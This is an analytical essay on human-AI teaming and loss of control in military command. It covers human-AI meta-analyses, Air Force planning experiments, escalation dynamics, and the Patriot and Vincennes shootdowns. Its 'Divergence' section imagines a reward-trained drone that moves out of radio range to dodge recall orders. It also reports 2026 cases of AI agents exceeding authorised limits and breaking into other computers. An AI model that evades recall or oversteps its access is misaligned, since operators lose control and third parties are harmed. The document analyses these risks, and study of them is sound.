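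People repair errors best when they have information the machine lacks. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) makes this point about forecasts, which human adjustment can improve if the algorithm is deficient or the person has relevant knowledge that it lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a child-welfare hotline where workers used a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A fault made some of the scores wrong. The workers still chose to investigate around 30% of the cases shown with the lowest scores, and their decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the displayed ones. They evidently used other information about the cases. The officer described earlier has much less information for catching an error, because all of the officer's evidence comes from the software that recommends the shot.

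For the same reason, two partners who fail on the same cases can't help each other much. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to prove that once the partners' errors overlap beyond a certain point, combining their answers according to each partner's confidence can't beat the better partner. Their formula for the exact limit is doubtful, since it rises with accuracy where their explanation says it should fall, but the basic idea doesn't depend on the formula. If a smoke screen defeats both a drone's software and the analyst watching its video, combining their answers won't reveal what is behind the smoke. The claim covers only combining answers the partners already have, not a conversation that leads to a new answer or a decision to send another drone.

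### What the experiments found

The largest test of human-AI synthesis in the years before chatbots came into wide use is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

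To compare tasks scored in different ways, Vaccaro and her co-authors used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one. Human-machine teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better partner working alone.

The losses came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. In these tasks, teams did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, teams did better by 0.19, but this gain was based on only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine work that needs human insight with routine work that a machine can do as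 well or better, so each partner can contribute. In most of the decision tasks, the machine made a complete decision and then a person made it again.

Which partner was better alone mattered even more. The team beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows this contrast well because the researchers kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

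| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. The table fits that explanation. If people and the AI had made their errors independently, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The bird-watchers came close to that score, but the review-readers fell far short. The explanation is still a hypothesis, though, and the errors may not have been independent.

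Results varied so much across the collection that the average is a poor guide to any single system. The average was also less clearly negative in the later experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. That resembles the role armed forces usually describe for officers, but it leaves other ways of dividing the work almost untested. Only three experiments assigned people and machines separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams did slightly better than either the person or the machine working alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

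The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI only, the kind that writes text and makes images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, following a plan registered beforehand. The search found 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier set.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
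|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second figure for 2026 comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed the eight experiments with the most unusual results, the shortfall shrank to 0.20. Some evidence also suggests that small studies exaggerated the benefit to people. AI agents may have missed or misread papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the overall result was the same in two largely separate sets of experiments on different kinds of AI.

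The 2026 analysis gives more support to dividing the work. Teams in which people and the AI handled different parts of a task did better, whether compared with people alone or with the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea for future experiments, because they tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests and because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

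Synthesis is still possible in particular jobs. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order. Some saw only the advice of a conventional planning algorithm, while others also saw a language model's recommendation based on that advice. People with the language model outscored both people with only the algorithm and the language model using the algorithm without a person, beating the better of the two by about 10%. This meets the test for synthesis, though the result covers only three scenarios of customer demand, and nobody in them was trying to deceive the participants.

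How an AI reports its confidence can also affect how well people decide with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with several AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When it separated them better, more participants beat both the AI and their own unaided score, and by a larger margin. This supports Zheng's version of hybrid intelligence, in which the machine refers cases to a person when its confidence is low. The older meta-analysis found no overall benefit from showing people the AI's confidence, perhaps because the benefit depends largely on whether that confidence is informative.

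These experiments mostly used civilian tasks, and the participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. None involved an enemy, and few put lives at risk. A military planner may be better trained than an online worker, but may also be tired, frightened and short of time. The closest thing to a direct military test comes from the US Air Force.

### The US Air Force's planning experiments

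In 2025 the Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, software companies and an Air Force team spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, the people who assign aircraft and weapons to tasks during a fight. The Air Force said decisions in the first experiment were seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

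The second experiment, in July 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for a target the crew had already identified. In an official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One system's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

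Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the experiments, was more reserved. He told reporters that machines had produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports Claude's example of a plan that uses a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud. He blamed the errors on the short time the companies had to build in checks, and expected a human to remain in the loop for the foreseeable future to check that plans would work.

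Claude's remarks are compatible with the official claim of equal accuracy, since people also produce plans that would fail. But the number of plans makes them hard for a person to check. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer would need 50 minutes to check the options for one problem, and ten seconds is probably too little to notice that a sensor cannot see through cloud. In practice the officer would look at the few options that the software ranked highest, so the quality of the ranking would matter more than the number of options.

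In the third experiment, in September 2025, participants from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had to produce complete plans for problems such as an airstrike, a damaged air base or a drifting navy ship. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the machines produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

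The comparison is between the best machine and typical people. Several teams entered software, but the published account gives no viability figure for the other entries. The best of several entries will usually look better than an average one, and part of its lead may be luck. It would be fairer to compare the best machine with the best human crew, or the average machine with the average crew.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the people also worked at a disadvantage. Most had trained for air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems in space, at sea and in electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years of training. They worked under time pressure, used stand-ins for their usual classified networks, and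 had to remember about 20 pages of briefing material. The machines received the same material, but the company behind the 97% system had first reorganised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Some of the 97% therefore reflects human preparation that a headquarters may not have time to do in a war.

People in war do face unfamiliar problems under pressure, so the result is still relevant despite the disadvantage. It may show where machines could help most, but not how the software would compare with experienced staff on problems they know.

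The Air Force ran the experiment, evaluated the plans and reported the results, and it has an interest in the success of a programme it wants to continue. It scored the plans without testing how they would work in battle, where a plan that is viable on paper can fail because the enemy moves, jams a radio link or has guessed what is coming. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers announced its effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. Claude said machines had overlooked weather two months before. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for making a plan that people can carry out.

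The published figures also provide little evidence about teams. The second experiment compared people alone with people using machines, and the headline figures from the third compare people alone with machines alone. To test for synthesis, the Air Force would need to report results for people, machines and teams on the same problems. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who works on the experiments for the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". She may be right, but the published figures don't support the claim. If the best software really produces viable plans 97% of the time, an officer's overrides would improve the results only if the officer were more than 32 times as likely to repair a bad plan as to spoil a good one.

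The third experiment can also be read more hopefully. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the machines' plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Drafting a plan is a creation task, the kind in which teams did relatively well in the 2024 meta-analysis. A machine could draft the plan and work out fuel and timing, and an officer who knows the commander's aims could then finish it instead of repeating the work. This would return to Licklider's original idea of leaving the preparation to the machine, though much more of the decision would already be made by the time the officer saw it.

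The Air Force moved further in this direction in May 2026, when it linked three tools so that one suggested what could be done about a target, the next matched it with weapons, and the third built the plan. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the gain. Linking tools can also compound errors. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quoted Ohlund as saying that analysis of the data was "ongoing", and neither article gives the number of viable plans.

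The Air Force held another experiment in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that researchers compared crews with and without the software, and quotes Frost as saying that a well-designed team can free up an operator's attention. The article gives no measurements of speed or quality. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where battle managers have to weigh trade-offs. These problems are the hardest to score, and they are also where an experienced officer is most likely to have knowledge the machine lacks.

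## How could commanders lose control without choosing to give it up?

The Air Force's battle managers had minutes to check a machine's plan and were not under fire. In war, events may move too fast for anyone to intervene, or rival forces may each hand decisions to machines because the other might do so first. Many systems may interact in ways that nobody can predict. A system may also pursue a goal other than its commander's. These four routes to a loss of control (speed, competition, complexity and divergence) often combine, but it helps to separate them because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, a clearer display gives an officer more time to think, but it doesn't make a rival more cautious.

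### Speed

To prevent a harm, someone has to detect what is happening, understand it, decide what to do, and transmit the decision to the weapon. They keep control only if

detecting + understanding + deciding + transmitting < *T*,

where *T* is the time that remains before the effect is irreversible.

For example, an anti-ship missile might fly at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, and so low that the ship's radar first detects it 20 kilometres away. It would arrive in about 24 seconds. The crew has less time than that to launch a defending missile, which needs time to reach its target. If the defending missile averages 1,000 metres a second and must hit at least three kilometres out, so that wreckage doesn't strike the ship, it needs three seconds of flight. The incoming missile reaches that point after 20 seconds, so *T* is 17 seconds. The radar and its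 software might take five seconds to form a track, an officer six to identify it and four to decide, and the launch order one, for a total of 16 seconds. The condition then holds with a second to spare, but it would fail if the missile had first appeared at 19 kilometres.

Now suppose the software fires by itself while the same officer watches, ready to veto. It launches six seconds after the first radar contact, and the two missiles meet about eight seconds later, eight kilometres from the ship. This defends the ship better because it leaves time for a second shot. But the officer, who had just enough time to approve the shot before, would now be too late to cancel it. Working at the same pace, they would finish at second 16, two seconds after the hit. So moving a person from in the loop to on the loop can remove their control even if their training, equipment and authority stay the same.

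Few things other than missiles fly at the example's 850 metres a second, so an officer is least likely to be looking at an airliner when time is shortest. An airliner would take about 80 seconds to cover the same distance. An air-defence accident is more likely if a crew keeps the settings it needs against missiles while slower aircraft are nearby.

The same condition applies to governments, over longer periods. Burgess Laird argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that military action could move faster than political decisions and leave leaders no time to exchange signals or look for a way out. Suppose a cabinet needs six hours to establish what happened in a skirmish and agree on a response, but machines on both sides can turn the skirmish into a naval battle within three hours. The cabinet has lost control of the escalation,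 even though every captain would still obey its orders.

### Forecasts of war at machine speed

Thomas Adams warned in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001) that battle would become too fast for people. In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, called this idea "hyperwar" in their article "On Hyperwar". As the American Security Project quotes it, hyperwar is conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described this cycle, and military writers usually take his lesson to be that the side with the faster cycle gains the advantage. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the article's scenes of autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air,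 in space and across computer networks.

According to a National Defense University summary of *AI Will Change War* (2021), Allen and Husain still wanted American forces to adopt safer and more explainable AI to keep their lead. Husain had a commercial interest in the future he was forecasting.

Some of the Chinese military thinkers in Kania's 2017 study also expected battle to become too fast for people, a point they called a "singularity". Commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", supervising while machines did most of the fighting. Kania thought China's armed forces might be less reluctant than America's to take people out of the loop, but would probably worry about controlling the machines.

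She also gave reasons not to treat the singularity as Chinese policy. She could not identify an official AI strategy for the armed forces, and their officers probably disagreed with one another. Some warned that AI was not "all powerful". Much of the enthusiasm came from Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. In Go, though, as in chess, no information is hidden from either player. Kania (2020) later found, in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, that the weapons China advertised as "intelligentized" had so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles.

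By late 2026, parts of these forecasts had come true. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports US Central Command's claim that American forces, with help from AI, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran early that year. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to decide on each one, because many teams worked at once and some of the targets may have been chosen well beforehand. If 50 teams had shared the work evenly, each would have had 72 minutes per target. The figure supports the prediction that war would speed up, but it can't show whether people lost control.

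The same article describes reports from Ukraine, in June and July 2026, of drones that found and attacked targets with no link to an operator. If those reports are right, machines are making some decisions to kill, as Adams and the others expected. But the drones may operate without a link to avoid jamming, which is useful even if an operator would have had plenty of time to decide.

The stronger predictions have not come true. People still plan campaigns and decide when to start and stop them, and no war has yet been fought with human decisions "almost entirely absent". Analysts have been wrong about this before. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, points out that some were already arguing in the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in combat. The idea of hyperwar applies best where both attack and defence consist of signals, as in cyber and electronic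 warfare. According to a December 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, defenders in these areas will inevitably take people out of the loop.

### Competition

Commanders who dislike delegating decisions to machines may do it anyway if they expect an enemy to. *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts Robert Work's question about how the United States should respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made faster decisions, even if the decisions were bad.

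A simple game shows why this is difficult. Two sides each choose whether to require human approval for every shot or let machines fire without it. The table gives invented scores for one side, and the same scores apply to the other. Higher is better.

| | Enemy requires approval | Enemy delegates |
|---|---|---|
| We require approval | 3 | 1 |
| We delegate | 4 | 2 |

Delegating earns a side 4 instead of 3 if the enemy requires human approval, and 2 instead of 1 if the enemy also delegates. So each side delegates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both earn 2, although both would have earned 3 if they had kept people in charge.

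This result depends heavily on the payoff of 4, which assumes that fast machines bring a real advantage against a slower enemy. If the machines also hit friendly forces and waste ammunition on decoys, delegating against a cautious enemy might earn only 2.5. Each side would then do best to keep people in charge as long as the other did the same, and would delegate only out of fear that the other might. Restraint is possible in this version of the game, but each side has to be able to tell what the other has chosen, which is hard because a warship looks the same whether or not a person has to order its missiles to fire. The Sasakawa article similarly points out that arms control is harder when many of the systems are software with no physical form.

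CNAS warns that policymakers may hasten the shift to machine-speed war merely by believing it is happening, particularly if they don't understand the limits of AI. Kania's report shows how two countries can encourage each other. Chinese researchers closely followed America's third offset strategy and feared falling a generation behind, and Kania warned Americans that China might overtake them.

Competition can also make armed forces test systems less thoroughly. Each side may field software early because it thinks the other will. CNAS, a think tank, calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety and suggests that similar pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. During the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven technologies into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

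Laird adds that fast weapons could affect when a country goes to war. A government that expects a sudden and powerful attack may want to strike first, since it might otherwise have to fight with whatever survived. It can face this pressure without having automated anything itself.

CNAS also offers some evidence against this route to losing control. In January 2021 it judged that talk of an AI arms race was overblown, that military spending on AI was fairly modest, and that armed forces were adopting AI much as they had adopted computers. But it says the pressure to cut corners is greatest just before and during a war, so peacetime restraint is weak evidence of how armies will behave in wartime.

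### Complexity

Commanders can also lose control of a conflict even when every machine does exactly what its owner told it to do. Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with drones, and each country's software follows a rule that seems sensible: keep one more drone in the air than the other side has. Each side starts with one drone, and the two programs take turns updating, one every ten seconds. After the first update the numbers are two to one, after the second two to three, and after a minute six to seven. After ten minutes they would be 60 to 61, if both countries had that many drones. Testing either program alone would show nothing wrong, because the fault lies in how the two rules combine, and neither country can test the other's software.

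*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) explains such problems with the ideas of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complicated organisations. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that people don't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, those effects spread quickly and leave little time to recover. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department seldom stops the others from working. Perrow thought systems with both properties were especially hard to manage, because unexpected problems call for people on the spot who can respond to what they see, but fast-spreading problems call for someone at the centre who can act for the whole system. In the strait, each drone operator would see only a few aircraft, while headquarters might see the whole pattern too late.

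The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. At the lowest point, about a trillion dollars of market value had disappeared. US regulators later traced the start to a program selling futures contracts for an investment fund. It sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth with each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

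A "flash war" would be an unintended conflict that grew in the same way, through patrols and missile launches instead of trades. In both cases, programs that work properly can produce a result that none of their owners wanted. A flash war would be worse in some respects, because no authority can pause two armed forces the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. Losses such as a sunk ship also can't be reversed, whereas exchanges were able to cancel some of that afternoon's trades.

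In other respects a flash war is less likely. Trading programs are allowed to act all day, but armed forces in peacetime usually do not let weapons fire without an order. Ships and drones also take time to move, and they run out of fuel and ammunition. The comparison with trading is therefore closest in cyber conflict, where programs can act within milliseconds. It is weaker at sea, where commanders on both sides would first have to give their machines standing permission to shoot.

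### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame to explore how such a crisis might develop. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the game, in which people played out a future conflict in East Asia. China, the United States and American allies including Japan all had large numbers of autonomous systems. China left many decisions to AI but still had many people aboard its ships and submarines. Japan and the United States kept decisions mainly with people and sent mainly uncrewed systems to the front.

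In the sequence of moves described in the Sasakawa article, China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, with little effect. The United States and Japan then held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous mode, while China just watched. Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the baffled American players could not see the point of this. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

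Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. When China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft, they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at both fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. It thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines faced the danger, and most likely when those roles were reversed. Players also adjusted their systems' autonomy to show resolve. That gives governments another reason to delegate, and one that loosened its control to look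 determined might be unable to tighten it in time.

The moves in the published account seem to be better evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. Blockades and submarine campaigns take days or weeks, and the automatic missile defences, the fastest systems mentioned, provoked nothing. The American side could not tell what the AI's blockade was for, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed craft was low-risk. The side with people in charge also killed first. RAND's two categories can explain this, since the submarine had a crew, but human decision-making didn't prevent the step that led to the missile attack.

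Japan and the United States took the less escalatory approach in the game but spent much of it reacting to China, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone who favours human control. A commander might conclude that they need to delegate more to machines to regain the initiative, as in the competition route.

RAND called the study exploratory. The game might have gone differently with other players, and a single sequence of moves can't show whether autonomy caused the escalation. Macak and Jensen point out that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that they strongly bias players towards action. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns analysts not to use combat games to study deterrence or escalation control, because political questions need different information from military ones.

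At least one other game suggests the opposite. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI each advised the United States on a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The human team threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations, imposed wider sanctions and sent escorts with merchant ships. The AI's recommendations were more defensive and aimed to avoid confrontation. This is also only one game, and an adviser's caution is weak evidence of how weapons would interact at high speed. The result is still evidence against the idea that handing decisions to a machine always makes a crisis more violent.

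### Divergence

Some failures are ordinary malfunctions. If a patrol drone crosses a border because its navigation failed, an operator who notices can call it back, and engineers can repair it.

A drone can also work as designed and still do something its commander doesn't want. For example, a drone told to keep a foreign warship in view might follow it into that country's waters. CNAS uses the example of an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. A human captain understands that the two parts of the order have to be balanced, and will sometimes ignore a rule that no longer makes sense. The software available when CNAS wrote could only follow its programming, and nobody can write rules for every situation. In a similar example from Laird, an enemy slows its attacks to show that it is ready to talk, but weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity treat the pause as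 a chance to advance.

The most serious possibility is a system that works against its operators. For example, engineers might train software by rewarding it for each minute it keeps a target in view. Because recall orders end missions early, the software could learn to move out of radio range when an order is likely. It would do this because interfering with its operators improves its score, even if it doesn't dislike anyone or understand what war is. An operator can still stop a drone that has a broken sensor or a badly chosen rule, as long as the stop command works, but in this case the software's behaviour prevents the command from working.

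Software that keeps learning after its release makes the last two problems harder to detect. In the Homeland Security Newswire article, Ayeza Areej observes that testers can certify a fixed system for known conditions, but a system that adapts in combat may no longer behave as it did in the tests. An enemy can also feed it misleading data. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that even a targeting program that doesn't adapt may give confident wrong answers in a new environment. The group campaigns for stricter rules on AI, and its warning concerns error rather than disobedience. But if neither is visible on the screen, an operator may have no reason to intervene.

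In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had exceeded their authorised limits, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. These incidents show that capable software can pursue a task by means its developers never approved, but they aren't evidence that a weapon would turn on its own side. The agents were general-purpose programs that could write code and use networks, whereas a drone that only recognises vehicles and steers towards them can't plan such actions. The cases are more relevant to command software built from similar models, especially if armed forces connect it to sensors, communications and weapons.

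### Can commanders delegate within limits?

Armed forces have their own reasons to avoid losing control, because they want weapons that hit the right target and obey recall orders. CNAS expects this interest in reliability, together with existing test procedures, to prevent many failures. It also notes that militaries accept accidents as a normal part of their work, even in training, and may put safety second if they fear falling behind. Commanders can also lose control when two sides' systems interact, even if each system is perfectly reliable, as in the strait example.

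A better way to handle the problem of speed is to set limits in advance. An officer can allow a ship's gun to fire only at objects that approach faster than 200 metres a second, within two kilometres, and only while the officer leaves it switched on. The gun then acts before anyone could intervene, but the officer made the important decisions hours earlier, when there was time to think. A maximum of ten drones on each side would also have stopped the contest in the strait at that number. Limits also help against divergent software if the software can't change them, so a small fuel tank is a safer way to limit range than an instruction not to fly too far.

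*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* challenges this reply, arguing that confining automation to tactical decisions will do little to contain its strategic effects because small disputes between states can have large consequences. A missile could destroy an airliner while staying within every limit on range, time and number of shots, and those limits would not control how governments react. Competition may also lead commanders to loosen the limits gradually, through changes that each seem reasonable at the time.

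Fast defensive systems are the best evidence that limits can work. Kania noted in 2017 that air defence and ship-borne missile defence were already highly automated. The Sasakawa article adds systems on armoured vehicles that automatically intercept anti-tank rockets. It argues that a human on the loop can keep the risk of escalation from defensive systems fairly low, although these systems may still misidentify a civilian aircraft. Such systems protect a small area and respond to something already approaching it. Two ships with automatic guns can sail near each other without triggering either gun, because neither fires until something attacks. But swarms allowed to seek out targets could treat each other's approach as an attack, and we can infer little about what would happen then from the good record of defensive guns.

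## How well have crews supervised automated air defences?

Crews have supervised automated air defences for about four decades, and the best-documented failures had different causes. In 2003, American crews of the Patriot missile system acted on the system's false reports of enemy missiles and destroyed two friendly aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after passing bad information to the captain, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing.

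### What Patriot and Aegis can do by themselves

Patriot is a US Army system that defends against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Its radar detects and classifies an object, and operators in a control station judge what it is, drawing on information from other sources. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise firing, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

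John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, has worked on Patriot for the US Army since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could automate the fighting almost entirely because commanders would accept very high risks in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly jets and airliners also fly. Hawley's early studies found its software "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

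In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. Some reported that they had nearly hit friendly aircraft. Hawley thinks the Army was nevertheless overconfident after the war. It then shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. He also objects to the automatic mode, which he describes as nearly all or nothing. An operator can stop an engagement but has few ways to influence how the software conducts it.

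Aegis combines a powerful ship's radar with computers that track many objects at once and display them to the crew. In 1988 the crew still had to identify each track, and the captain had to turn a firing key before the ship could fire a missile. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Aegis, Patriot and the Phalanx gun among the systems that can select and attack targets without a human under defined conditions. The crew did not use that capability against the airliner. One of the Vincennes's two Phalanx guns was in automatic mode that morning, but a "hold fire" setting kept it from shooting.

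### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Americans had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, according to a British defence ministry summary quoted by The Register (2004). Hawley adds that the system itself made this classification and that the rules of engagement allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had failed. The British also blamed the operators' inexperience and heavy reliance on technology, and found that the crew lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the jet.

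Commanders responded by telling crews to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave crews a chance to take a second look.

In early April this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the headquarters that coordinated several batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

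An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought the director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. He thinks both crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts that the second crew knew for certain it had fired on an F-18. I think Hawley is right that the director was not solely to blame, because commanders had created a procedure in which an order to prepare could also fire a missile.

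At least some operators had reason to distrust their screens. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), the television reporter Robert Riggs, who spent part of the war with a Patriot battery, recalled that its display showed ballistic missiles that did not exist. At other times the system labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. That battery's crew, at least, does not seem to have simply trusted the system. But even a crew that suspects the system makes mistakes may be unable to tell which track is wrong.

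The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found several causes. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that crews had learned to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks. Friend-or-foe identification had "performed very poorly". The batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could have warned them. SpaceNews reported that the board thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

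According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their ability to keep track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

These causes need different fixes. With better training, the tactical director might have remembered which mode the batteries were in, but training could not have repaired the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment or connected a battery to the radar planes. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board was impatient with the delay in fixing the underlying problem, which it called "not exactly a surprise".

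After the F-18 was mistaken for a missile and shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before such approval can. The restriction protected friendly pilots but largely gave up the defence that the automatic mode was meant to provide. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar rules were still in place.

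### What Aegis showed aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. Seven minutes later two missiles from the cruiser hit the plane and killed all 290 people on board.

In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that the ship's computer tapes and the crew's testimony differed on almost every important point.

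| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-or-foe reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, as well as Mode III |
| Height near launch | 12,950 feet and rising | About 7,800 feet and falling |
| Speed near launch | 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Type of aircraft | None from the sensors | F-14 fighter |

Only military aircraft use Mode II, and the ship's intelligence linked code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. An operator saw that code on a separate indicator, which received replies from an area the operator had to move by hand. The operator left that area near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The main system never attached the code to the airliner,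 but the operator announced a possible F-14, several people heard it, and someone typed "F-14" beside the airliner's track on one of the large screens.

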